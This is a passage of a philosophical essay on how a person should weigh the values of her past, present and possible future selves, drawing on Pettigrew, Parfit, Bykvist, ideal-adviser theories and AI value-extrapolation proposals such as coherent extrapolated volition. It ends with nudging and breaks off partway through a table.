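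Pettigrew thinks that opting in is the right choice, and that Fernando's distance from his retired self helps to explain why. If distance in time alone fixed the weights, the retired self could still prevail by wanting the money intensely enough, and Fernando would hardly give in just because he expected to become greedier. But if weight also depends on how similar the two selves' values are, a greedier self gets less weight. Pettigrew says that this loss of weight balances the stronger preference, so Fernando still opts in, but that is true only if the weight falls fast enough. If each doubling of the later self's preference reduced its weight by only a third, a strong enough preference would still win.

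Burri's Fernanda is the reverse of Fernando. She wants portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. Given the same numbers as Fernando, she should commit the money to portraits if her present self gets more than two-thirds of the weight. She is also as close to her present self as Fernando is to his. So the considerations that lead Pettigrew to favour charity in Fernando's case favour portraits in hers, even though her later values are morally better. Burri notes that Pettigrew seems at one point to suggest that Fernando should give to charity for moral reasons.

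Pettigrew can allow Fernanda to give her later values extra weight on moral grounds. He doesn't claim to have listed everything that might affect the weights, and he says the few constraints he accepts are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He also considers giving no weight at all to a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to approve of oppression. Wanting a portrait of one's cat isn't impermissible, so Fernanda would need the milder principle that morally better values deserve more weight, other things being equal.

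Burri agrees that the theory could easily include such a principle, but she objects that it could include almost any other principle too. Whatever Fernanda decides, she can probably find weights that make her decision come out best. The formula can serve as a check, because if no weights would justify a decision, she has reason to ask why. But people who hoped it would help them decide will find this role "disappointingly auxiliary".

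A defender of Pettigrew can reply that the standard theory is no different, since it doesn't determine how much someone choosing whether to take an umbrella should mind getting wet. Burri largely concedes this and doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance. But someone choosing whether to take an umbrella usually knows how much she minds rain, whereas Aneri wanted to find out how much her police self should count.

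### Which self economists put in charge

Economists who advise governments face the same question when people's choices conflict over time. Behavioural economists often describe a person as two selves, such as a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and usually side with the planner. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, examine several rules for deciding which self has authority:

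- Under the present rule, each self decides while it is the present one. This fits the economist Robert Sugden's view that economists should promote institutions that let people pursue whatever they want, however inconsistent their preferences are.
- Under the priority rule, the first self binds the later ones, provided it takes responsibility for what happens to them.
- Under the majority rule, the preference that most of a person's selves share prevails. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein have suggested letting majority preferences guide how planners present choices to a population, though they recognize that a majority may be badly informed.
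- Under the weighting rule, some selves count for more than others. Mitrouchev and Buonomo place Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel here, because on their approach only the fully rational self's choices count.

Under both the present and priority rules, Aneri should take the conservation job, though if she joined the police, the present rule would use her preferences at that point to decide whether she should stay. The majority rule gives no clear answer because the majority depends on which job she takes. If she joins the police for thirty years, most of her selves will prefer police work, but if she takes the conservation job, they will all prefer conservation.

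The weighting rule works best when one self is clearly confused or impulsive. Someone who eats a cake and regrets it an hour later may have good reason to trust the calmer self. Pettigrew doubts that such cases involve a change of values. He thinks a tempted person keeps her values but an urge interferes with acting on them, which would explain why she feels torn. Neither Aneri nor the officer she might become is confused or impulsive, so asking which of them is rational doesn't help.

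Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider all these rules arbitrary. Even a rule favouring a person's "mature and reasonable" years, they object, would ignore differences between people, because one person may understand her life best at 24 and another at 67. The economist Cyril Hédoin proposes a weighted sum of the selves' utilities, much as Pettigrew does, but acknowledges that the right weights are hard to know. Sunstein thinks that choosing between selves may require a moral judgement or some outside standard of what makes a life better.

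Mitrouchev and Buonomo propose first settling what makes someone the same person over time. If the answer is psychological relations, for example, a rule based on a person's psychology would have an advantage over one based on social norms. They admit that philosophers have no consensus on this. Even a consensus might not help Aneri, because on most accounts of personal identity she will still be Aneri after police training. She could be certain that both selves are hers and still not know how much weight to give each.

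## Whether abandoned preferences still count

Pettigrew's weighted average can include a person's past selves as well as her possible future ones. The calculations for Aneri left out her past selves, and most people would probably agree with that, but it is harder to justify than it seems. If the values Aneri would have as an officer can count before she holds them, we need to explain why the values she held at 18 stop counting once she has given them up.

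### Fifty years of saving Venice

Parfit uses this problem against the self-interest theory. Its defenders often appeal to temporal neutrality, the idea that it makes no difference when in a life something happens. Many also think that what is good for a person is getting what she wants. Together, these claims imply that past desires matter. People who think only pleasure matters can avoid the problem, since nobody can now make a past experience more pleasant. But we can often still bring about something a person used to want.

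Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours. Neither desire depends on his continuing to have it. He works to save the city and pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If he stops paying into the fund, he can spend the money on what he wants now.

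Suppose a desire counts for more the stronger it is and the longer it lasts. If the desire to save Venice has a strength of 6 for fifty years and the new passion has a strength of 9 for five, multiplying strength by duration gives 300 for Venice and 45 for the new passion. A temporally neutral theory then implies that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to continue and never will again.

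One objection to counting abandoned preferences is that nothing can fulfil a desire that no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, answers that a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens. Someone can want to give money to Oxfam next year even if he has become selfish and changed his mind by then. Dying people also have wishes about what will happen after their deaths, and these would have little point if they could be fulfilled only while the person still held them.

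A second reply is that getting what one wants matters only because of the pleasure it brings. This would exclude abandoned desires, but also many others, such as Rønnow-Rasmussen's desire that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever learns that they are.

Yet he also finds it hard to accept that abandoned preferences count in full. In his example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to strongly oppose a sale but recently changed her mind. She would now quite like him to sell, though less than she once wanted him to keep the house. If the strength of a preference is all that matters, Tom should keep it, even though his sister is the only person who cares and she now wants him to sell.

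### Changing one's mind and losing interest

A self-interest theorist could say that people may ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but it doesn't help the theory, because by the same reasoning Nagel's young man may ignore his future love of security, and under the self-interest theory he may not.

The reply also doesn't cover desires that fade without any change of judgement, as Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet did. If temporal neutrality is correct, he has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he has no desire to. Most people would find that hard to believe. But if he has no such reason because the desire is past, then the timing of a desire matters, and the self-interest theorist must explain why Parfit should give full weight to his future desires and none to his past ones.

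An obvious explanation is that the later self will live with the result and the young poet won't. This works for comfort and contentment, but less well for desires about things the person will never experience, such as what happens to Venice after his death. Many theories of well-being count those desires too.

Bykvist argued in 2003 that a theory can avoid the problem without excluding past preferences just because they are past. His later diagonal view of periods is one way to do this. On that view, neither the young poet's wishes about middle age nor an old man's regrets about it affect how well middle age goes. The view therefore treats past and future preferences alike, and it doesn't require Parfit to write poems. The fifty years spent on Venice might still add to the value of his life as a whole.

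### An atheist asks for a priest

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly by what he had wanted ten years earlier. He used this as an objection to utilitarians who aim to satisfy desires, since their theory seems unable to explain why this is strange. Richard Hare, another moral philosopher, wanted to drive trains as a small boy. He imagines being unexpectedly offered a job as an engine driver just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asks whether his childhood ambition should carry any weight.

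Pettigrew takes Brandt to hold that every past self must get zero weight in every decision. A single case in which someone may reasonably give a past self even a little weight would refute this view. Brandt discusses a possible counterexample, which he attributes to Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and comes to want a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, and many people find this conclusion unwelcome.

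Brandt replies that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and that he should ignore it. Pettigrew answers that Bill would then have no values left to decide by, because Brandt has already excluded the old ones. This may be unfair to Brandt, who might mean that Bill should go by what he would want now if he were calm, which could still be to die as an atheist.

Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed, since he denies that temptation changes what people value. He compares Bill to someone who believes a plane crash is very unlikely but is so anxious about one that she takes a long journey overland. Bill still values integrity more than comfort, so he shouldn't call the priest even by his present values. Economists, by contrast, usually treat temptation as a brief change in preferences. On that account, Bill's atheism is a past value, and anyone who thinks he shouldn't call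 the priest has to give that value weight.

To support this reading, Pettigrew describes Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican to look at the art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she returns to it every day and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is in a car accident, and hardly anyone would object when, dying, she asks for a priest. Brenda is as close to death as Bill, and she was an atheist until that trip, but her conversion, unlike his, seems genuine.

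The comparison is persuasive, but it means we can't use the deathbed case to decide whether past values count. If Bill is only tempted, his present values explain why he should resist. If he has calmly and sincerely changed, he is like Brenda, and it no longer seems wrong for him to call the priest.

### The grandmother and the musician

Pettigrew therefore argues from a different case. Roshni's grandmother did hard manual work for long hours to put Roshni's mother through school. Later, the grandmother gave up painting, country walks and reading about scientists' lives to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She has now died. She never said that she wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni knows that she did. Roshni leans very slightly against going. If she decided to go because of her grandmother's wish and sacrifices, nobody would tell her she should have ignored the wish because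 it was past.

For years Blandine wanted to play in a band and express emotions she couldn't put into words. She practised her instruments when she would have liked to see her friends, and she studied hard because she didn't expect to earn much from music. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now cares most about particle physics. Friends invite her to join their band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics, which she earned through her years of study.

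Pettigrew's argument that Blandine may take her old ambition into account has these steps:

1. It is reasonable to want to do good for someone whose sacrifices have benefited you.
2. You can do good for someone who no longer exists by bringing about what they valued.
3. So Roshni may give some weight to her grandmother's wish.
4. Blandine's past selves also made sacrifices that benefit her now.
5. Past selves don't differ from other people in any way that matters here.
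6. So Blandine may give some weight to what her past selves wanted.

The second step depends on a broad idea of benefit. Pettigrew thinks we benefit people whenever we bring the world closer to their permissible values, even if they never find out, as when someone secretly donates to a friend's favourite charity. Anyone who thinks a benefit must affect a person's experience will reject this step.

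The conclusion is modest, because past preferences can count without changing the choice. Suppose Blandine now values physics at 8 and the band at 3, her past selves valued physics at 2 and the band at 9, and her future selves will agree with her present one. If her past selves together get weight w and the others get the rest, physics scores 8 − 6w and the band scores 3 + 6w. The band scores higher only if w is above 5/12, so she could give her past selves a third of the weight and still study physics.

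### Dying with a value and dropping it

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up her ambition herself. Pettigrew replies that the contrast disappears if we think of Blandine as a group of selves, because none of the musician selves changed her mind. Each stopped existing with her values intact, as the grandmother did. He points out that people who have changed this way often say "I was a different person then".

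Pettigrew also suggests why the contrast seems important. Someone who regards values as opinions about a single correct scale will assume that Blandine's present opinion already takes account of her earlier ones. Roshni's opinion, however, may not yet reflect what her grandmother knew about the value of education, so Roshni has more reason to listen to her. Pettigrew himself rejects the single scale, and he adds that this explanation would make the grandmother's sacrifices irrelevant, since her opinion would be equally good evidence if she had made none.

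A closer comparison would be a grandmother who is still alive and has changed her mind. Suppose she made the same sacrifices and wanted the same thing for years, but now thinks Roshni would do better as an apprentice. It seems odd for Roshni to go to university because of her grandmother's earlier wish, just as it seems odd for Tom to keep the house because of his sister's earlier wish. Pettigrew could say that the grandmother's earlier selves never changed their minds either. But the same is true of Tom's sister's earlier selves, and it doesn't make her old preference seem more important.

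Without a promise, a living person's change of mind usually seems to cancel the earlier wish, which is a good reason to doubt that Roshni's case supports the conclusion about Blandine. The young Russian's wife can reasonably stay loyal to ideals that her husband has abandoned, but she had made a promise, and nobody promised Blandine's past selves anything.

### When a past self has a claim

So far the argument concerns only what Blandine may do. Pettigrew also thinks she sometimes must give weight to her past selves' preferences. Under his Beneficiary Principle, a person must do so if she has justly benefited from certain sacrifices those selves made. He first defends the same principle for cases where one person benefits from another's sacrifices.

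The obligation holds only if the benefit is just, so a daughter whose expensive schooling gives her an unfair advantage doesn't owe this kind of consideration to the parents who paid for it. The obligation is stronger if the person sought the benefit, and weaker if she could not have refused it. It also grows with the benefactor's sacrifice. A student owes more to someone who remortgaged a house to pay her fees than to a billionaire who hardly noticed the cost.

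Finally, there must have been a real sacrifice. Pettigrew wants to rule out what he calls moral blackmail, in which someone does favours to make another person indebted to them. He therefore says that an act is a sacrifice only if the person doing it doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't get any even if everything went as intended.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this sort. He argued that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment, however much they enjoy the books. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a group whose members take turns making all the decisions, perhaps because a kidnapper has forced them to. Whoever is in charge ought to consider what the others want, whether or not she ought to want it herself. He compares this to a single life, in which the power to decide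 passes from earlier selves to later ones. But the group members who aren't in charge have a claim because they have no power, even though nobody has sacrificed anything. If the analogy holds, it therefore supports giving weight to every past self, including the boy who wanted to drive trains.

Pettigrew's definition of sacrifice creates a problem for his own examples. He says that if Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, her teaching was an investment, not a sacrifice. It was a sacrifice only if her grandmother wanted Roshni to have the choice of going. But then Roshni would respect the purpose of the sacrifice by making up her own mind.

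Blandine's case is worse. Pettigrew first says that she practised and studied in pursuit of her life in music. This looks like an investment on his definition, because she would have had the reward if things had gone as she intended. He imagines a different motive when he applies the Beneficiary Principle, which is that she wanted to put her later self in a strong position to choose, but few teenagers practise the guitar for that reason. The principle might still apply to someone who saved money for whatever her older self would want, but that past self would have no complaint about how the older one spent it.

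### Finishing what an earlier self began

In *Prudence and past selves* (2018), Dorsey looks for a reason to care about past selves that doesn't depend on gratitude. He accepts that people may favour the present and future for some kinds of good, but argues that prudence requires them to be neutral between times about the success of long-term projects. Kauppinen sets out the reasoning in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. Someone who starts to knit a sweater needs her later self to finish it, and expects that self to recognize the effort she has already made. But she is also the later self of someone who began earlier projects. If she gives those projects no weight, she refuses her earlier self the cooperation she demands from her later one. On this argument, Blandine can't start a physics degree and count on her later self to complete it while treating her years of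 music as irrelevant.

Blandine could avoid the inconsistency by expecting her later self to finish the degree only if she still cares about physics then. If she doesn't, Blandine would be happy for her to abandon it.

Kauppinen objects that Dorsey treats a person's past and present selves as separate when he describes what they expect of each other, but as one person when he describes what she owes to herself. If the selves are separate, a present self who ignores a past one may be unfair, but she isn't imprudent. If they are the same person, caring about her past good needs no special justification, because it is her own good. Kauppinen prefers the second option. The same dilemma could undermine Pettigrew's comparison between Blandine and Roshni, which depends on treating Blandine's past selves as other people.

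On Kauppinen's view, merely having wanted something gives a person no reason to do it later. If someone longed at 11 to spend his fiftieth birthday on a rollercoaster and now dreads the idea, going would do him no good. But a person can still benefit when a worthwhile aim he worked towards and then gave up is achieved. If he has stopped trying to publish his poems and a friend persuades a good publisher to take them, he benefits because his earlier efforts have succeeded.

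Kauppinen distinguishes this from the sunk cost fallacy, in which people stick with something because of what they have already spent on it. He agrees that it is irrational to use a $120 concert ticket when someone offers a free ticket to see a better band, because going to the first concert wouldn't make buying the ticket a noticeably better investment. But later choices can sometimes change what past efforts amounted to. He describes Jerry, a lawyer who once struggled with addiction and can now work either with immigrants or with young people who have problems like his. The jobs are equally worthwhile and would make him equally happy, but only the second would put his worst years to use.

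Jerry wasn't trying to help anyone when he was drinking, so an effort can gain value from a project that the earlier self didn't have. Blandine's years of study have earned her a place to read physics, so they aren't wasted if she takes it. Her hours of practice are a better argument for the band. But Kauppinen thinks that present aims normally take priority over past ones of equal worth, since people could hardly carry out long plans otherwise. An abandoned aim should take priority only if it was clearly better. He imagines someone who was close to a breakthrough in solar cells when he joined a cult that wants to fill a lake with rubbish. That person would do better to return to his old project.

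### Trustees and delegates

Ahmed's objection to Pettigrew is more basic, because it applies even if Roshni's and Blandine's cases are alike. He agrees that Roshni ought to care about her grandmother's wish. But this is a claim about what Roshni should value now, and it doesn't mean that her grandmother's values count separately from her own.

Suppose that Roshni values going to university at 5 and not going at 5.2, before she considers her grandmother's wish that she go. If honouring the wish is worth a further 0.5 to her, going is worth 5.5 and she should go. The calculation uses only Roshni's utilities. Her grandmother's wish is one of the facts she cares about, like the cost of the course. If she also averaged in her grandmother's utilities, she would count the wish twice.

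Ahmed distinguishes a delegate, who presents the wishes of the people she represents whether or not she shares them, from a trustee, who acts on their behalf but uses her own judgement. The weighted average makes the present self a delegate, because it adds in the other selves' utilities as they are. As a trustee, the present self could care a great deal about her other selves, and even make sacrifices for them, while deciding entirely by her own values.

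This threatens the weight given to future selves as much as the weight given to past ones. Whenever Pettigrew gives an example in which it seems right to consider another self, Ahmed can say that the present self ought to care about that self. If this reply always works, no case would require giving positive weight to any self but the present one. Pettigrew's rule would then reduce to following present preferences.

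Pettigrew's best reply is probably the example of a group whose members take turns deciding. The other members could fairly complain if the person in charge did only what she thought was good for them, even if she meant well. They seem entitled to a delegate who acts on their wishes. Ahmed could answer that she ought to value respecting their wishes, but she would then have to value this whatever the wishes were and in proportion to their strength, which is very close to giving them a vote.

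The two roles are hard to separate for past selves. The retired Fernando may be ill or lonely, so a trustee can look after him in ways unrelated to his views on charity. But nobody can make the young musician Blandine happier than she was. A trustee can now only do something she wanted, and would do it only if she judged it worth doing.

The dispute matters most when the present self doesn't care. If Blandine feels no loyalty to her years of music, Pettigrew can say that she gives her past selves too little weight, and Ahmed can say that she fails to value something she should. Both criticisms would be largely moral. The two theories differ more in Aneri's case. On Pettigrew's theory, the 7 that the officer would give to police work raises that job's score if the officer has any weight, whereas on Ahmed's it makes no difference unless Aneri cares, or ought to care, whether the officer would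 be content.

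## Whether fuller information would make the selves agree

All the answers so far assume that Aneri's selves will go on disagreeing. But people sometimes disagree only because one of them is missing a fact or has reasoned badly, and the same might be true of one person's selves. If they all knew everything relevant and thought it through, they might want the same thing, in which case nobody would have to choose between them. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with better information and reasoning.

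The idea is most convincing when someone has made a simple mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. Information can also add desires. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, describes someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it, and so has some reason to try it. Learning the facts would not require either person to give up anything they care about.

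### Ideal advisers and extrapolated wishes

Peter Railton built a theory of a person's good on this idea in 1986. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition, which compares a person, A, with an improved version of A called A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's psychology, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means to ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

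The last step matters because A and A+ have different needs. If A wants to see a film, A has a reason to look up the showing times, but A+ already knows them and has no wish to look. A should therefore take A+'s advice without copying A+'s desires. Theories of this kind are called ideal-adviser theories.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), as a goal for a very advanced AI system. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people would share them under those conditions.

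Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, point out that ideal-adviser theories and CEV have different aims. An ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a way for a machine to find out what people value, and could be useful even if only roughly accurate. They call the version for one person "Personal CEV".

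In the basic method, as a comment on their post describes it, the machine builds a model that predicts how a person decides and separates what she wants for its own sake from what she believes about the world. It then replaces her beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. If she was about to drink bleach because she thought it was water, the machine would conclude that she wants water.

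This method would not help Aneri, who already has accurate beliefs about both jobs. Anyone who expects her present self and her police self to agree must think that information or reflection would change what each self wants for its own sake.

### Why informed selves can still disagree

Bykvist considers idealized preferences as a way out of the contradiction he derives from World-Bound Well-Being and Dominance. If all of a person's possible selves had the same ideal preferences, the grids that cause the trouble could never arise. His argument against relying on this has four steps:

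1. Idealizing a self means giving her all the relevant facts and correcting her mistakes about means to ends.
2. What she then wants still depends on her psychological make-up.
3. Some options would drastically change a person's personality, character and beliefs.
4. So the selves who live different options may bring different make-ups to the idealization, and nothing guarantees that they will want the same things afterwards.

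Suppose Aneri and the officer she might become both read a complete and accurate account of a police career. It describes how seldom officers can depart from procedure. Aneri dislikes this and the officer approves of it, although neither has misunderstood anything.

A defender of idealization could reply that the account should also cover how each self's attitudes would change. In Bykvist's marriage case, the single self would rather be married, but he might see no point in marrying if he learned that he wouldn't like it once married. Bykvist accepts that this reply works when a person wants something only on the condition that they will go on wanting it, and he guesses that many people now see marriage this way.

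Suppose each of Aneri's selves cares only about how much she will like her job. Once they know how the jobs would turn out, they will all value conservation at 6 and police work at 7. Every row of the grid then matches the diagonal, so the selves agree with one another and with the diagonal view.

The reply fails for ideals. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred may want to be married even if he will stop wanting it. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Telling him about that future wouldn't weaken the desire. The same is true of Aneri's objection to obedience, if it is an ideal.

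One could define ideal desires so that all the selves must share them, for example as the desires a self would have if she knew all the facts about value and cared only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist answers that ideal desires would then be an "idle wheel", because a person's good would just be whatever is objectively desirable in her life, and mentioning her desires would add nothing. Such desires also wouldn't help Aneri choose between conservation and police work if the two are equally worthwhile, since every idealized self would be indifferent between them.

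The philosopher David Enoch raised a related problem in 2005. We check that a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows; if it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's judgement makes sense if there is an independent truth about what she should want, but many who appeal to idealized desires deny that there is one. They can still say that information prevents mistakes like drinking petrol. Preventing such mistakes is a good reason to correct Aneri's beliefs about the jobs, but it gives no reason to expect her selves to end up with the same values.

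Bykvist's argument shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. His idealization is also fairly limited, because it corrects factual beliefs and reasoning about means but includes no reflection on ends. Horne cites the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks that people mostly gain and lose basic desires by asking whether their desires can be justified as a whole. An officer who prized conformity at work and initiative in her children might revise one of those values after asking this. But the reflection wouldn't determine which one, so it could move her values further from those of her earlier self as easily as closer to them.

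### One adviser with many standpoints

Even a single starting self may lead to several ideal selves. Horne describes Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and cares a great deal about protecting the environment. With full information, she might find that life as a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist, an investment banker in green technology or even an eco-terrorist would suit her equally well.

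Horne argues that this leaves two possibilities. One ideal Greenie may be able to consider all these lives together and find them equally attractive, but then her advice doesn't help the real Greenie choose. Otherwise, several ideal Greenies develop from the same woman and disagree. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence.

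Connie Rosati doubts that one adviser could hold such different standpoints together. Norlin explains why in a 1995 review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. An adviser can easily help someone choose between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating either flavour leaves the person's tastes unchanged. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer one.

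David Sobel reached a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). As Muehlhauser and Williamson summarize it, his argument assumes that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering life as an officer, among memories of many other lives, may be very different from being an officer. The person giving the advice would not be any of the selves whose lives she is comparing, and Sobel thinks she might also have gone mad.

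Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her objection doesn't apply if the adviser knows only as much as the person herself could know. This is a fair reply, but the theory then avoids the problem of many standpoints by choosing one of them. If Aneri's adviser knows only what Aneri can take in with her present sensibilities, the adviser will judge police work from Aneri's present standpoint.

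Rosati also doubts that a person has to care what her adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) discusses Rosati's charge that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivations. Aneri's adviser would then take her objection to obedience into account, but only because the adviser started from the Aneri who has that objection.

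### Four ways to extrapolate Aneri

Anyone extrapolating Aneri's wishes therefore has to decide which self to start from. If the process leads to several selves, they also need a rule for combining the results. Each of the main answers to whose preferences count implies a different instruction. The table assumes that full information leaves the numbers in Aneri's original grid unchanged. A branch is a life she might lead.

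| Instruction | Conservation | Police | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealize the present self | 6 | 2 | conservation |
| Idealize the later self in the conservation branch | 6 | 2 | conservation |
| Idealize the later self in the police branch | 4 | 7 | police |
| Ask each branch about its own life | 6 | 7 | police |
| Average the present and later selves in each branch equally | 6 | 4.5 | conservation |

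Idealizing the present self is close to the deliberative version of Parfit's present-aim theory. It corrects Aneri's beliefs and reasoning but otherwise leaves her values alone, and the officer's contentment matters only as much as the informed Aneri would care about it. Like Parfit's theory, it gives different results before and after the change. Sobel makes the general point that a person whose outlook changes has a different informed self at each time.

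Telling Aneri to consult an idealized later self doesn't settle which self to consult until Aneri has picked a branch. Specifying an older and wiser self doesn't help, since each branch could contain one.

On the diagonal view, the extrapolator asks each branch only about its own life. It would ask the officer how much she values her life, but not which job Aneri should take. No single adviser then has to appreciate both lives, but comparing the branches' answers still requires a common scale.

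Averaging requires a common scale as well as weights. The table averages the selves within each branch, as Pettigrew does. One could instead average the two later selves' ratings of each job, giving (6 + 4)/2 = 5 for conservation and (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 for police work. This method counts the officer's opinion of conservation, which Pettigrew leaves out.

CEV combines several of these instructions. Any self could know more and think faster. The instruction to imagine us closer to the people we wish to be gives authority to present wishes about what to become, so it would favor Ullmann-Margalit's Old Person, who preferred not to turn into a contented but boring father. The instruction to imagine us having grown up further together involves a process of development, which can change values. If a machine simulated ten years of study and argument for Aneri, those years might change her as much as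 police training would. The result could depend on whether she met contented or disillusioned officers first.

### Combining the branches

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that the machine simulate versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, and that some of these form a parliament whose members vote and trade. They think this deals with most of Sobel's objections, because no single adviser has to live every life. They admit that no member would have the experience to judge all the others' lives, and that the choice of members matters. Members picked at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to someone would drive her insane.

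The choice of members matters in Aneri's case too. If the two branches have equal numbers of seats, they tie, and adding her present self breaks the tie in favour of conservation, however many seats each branch has. Somebody therefore has to decide which selves belong in the parliament before it can be used to reach a decision.

Horne considers three rules for dealing with many ideal selves. The first is to follow the one most like the actual self. This would favour Aneri's conservation self, but Horne objects that it is unclear whether to measure similarity by the number, strength or duration of the values they share. Each ideal self also has an equal claim to be an improved version of the same person. If the actual self were reliable enough to decide between them, there would have been less reason to idealize it.

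The second rule lets the ideal selves vote, perhaps by ranking the options. Horne expects some voting method would nearly always produce a winner, but doubts the result would motivate the actual person. That person could hardly do the calculation herself, and the selves who supported the winning option might have done so for contradictory reasons.

Horne prefers a third rule, which selects the ideal self a person would choose to be if she could survey them all. She should do what that self would want her to do. She need not choose the most familiar one. Greenie, for example, might look at the eco-terrorist and realize that this was what she had been looking for all along. But her actual, imperfect self still makes the choice, based on what appeals to her now. For Aneri, this means that her pre-change self decides. If she became an officer, she would have a new set of ideal selves, and the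 officer would choose among them.

It may also matter whether the search for agreement comes before or after extrapolation. In the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one contributor argues that people's wishes become harder to reconcile the further they are extrapolated, and suggests finding humanity's shared wishes first and extrapolating those. The same could be tried with one person, but Aneri and the officer would then have to compromise before either had the information that was supposed to make compromise unnecessary.

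### When the branches agree and when they don't

Even if all of Aneri's informed selves preferred the same job, not every view would recommend that she take it. In the grid Bykvist uses to derive his contradiction, the self who lives life 1 values life 1 at 0 and life 2 at −2, while the self who lives life 2 values them at 8 and 6. Suppose the present self values them at 5 and 3. All three prefer life 1, so an extrapolator who idealized any one of them, or let them vote, would recommend it. But asking each later self about her own life gives 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2. Averaging each of those values with the present self's value for the same life gives 2.5 and 4.5, so both methods recommend life 2, which none of the selves prefers.

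If all the selves assign the same value to each life on a common scale, all the instructions give the same answer whatever the weights. This condition is much stronger than agreement on which life to choose. The agreement should also have the right source. If the extrapolator simulated police training in every branch, all the selves might come to love conformity, but this would not help Aneri decide whether to join the police.

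If the selves agree only in part, an extrapolator could still act on the wishes they share without choosing between them. Most of the informed Greenies might reject terrorism, for example, which would leave Greenie with several acceptable careers. Aneri's selves might all agree that nobody should mislead her about either job.

Where the selves disagree, more information may not help to choose an instruction. Aneri and the officer could both understand every procedure in the table, and each could still prefer one that favours her own values. A machine following the CEV rule would do nothing, because the extrapolated wishes don't converge. But if the police offer expires on Friday and the council's doesn't, doing nothing until Saturday leaves Aneri with only the conservation offer.

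## When a policymaker or an AI assistant decides for a changing person

Nobody in Aneri's story is trying to change what she wants. But a government short of police officers might want her to enrol, or she might let an AI assistant manage her career. Either could then influence her choice, and so which self she becomes. If she ends up a contented officer, they can cite her contentment as proof that they chose well, even though they helped produce it. People can also produce their own later approval, for instance by taking a pill, but they at least make that decision by the values they already hold, which a government or an assistant may not share.

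### Nudges that create their own approval

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option, without removing the others or making them costly. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized the idea, mostly defend nudges that help people reach their own ends. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2023) gives the example of a library cafeteria that lists healthy dishes at the top of its menu, because people tend to choose what they see first. This makes customers who want long and healthy lives, but give in to temptation in the queue, more likely to get what they already wanted.

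Thaler and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew interprets this test as hypothetical. We imagine asking the person after the nudge, when she has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. We should ask whether she is glad that somebody nudged her, as well as whether she is glad of what she chose, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

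Paul and Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often goes wrong when the choice changes the person's values. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers to remain childless, but that if he adopted a child he would love it so much that he would prefer to be a parent. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad of it, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered him towards something he didn't want and made him want it. Idealizing his later judgement doesn't help, since he need not be mistaken about anything. The test in effect applies "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning on someone else's behalf, and it would also permit a government to nudge Deborah into conceiving while she has the virus.

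An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after the nudge. This protects someone who wants to stay childless, but Pettigrew describes a second case in which it fails. In both cases, the person keeps his present values if he doesn't adopt a child.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent: present self | 12 | 8 |
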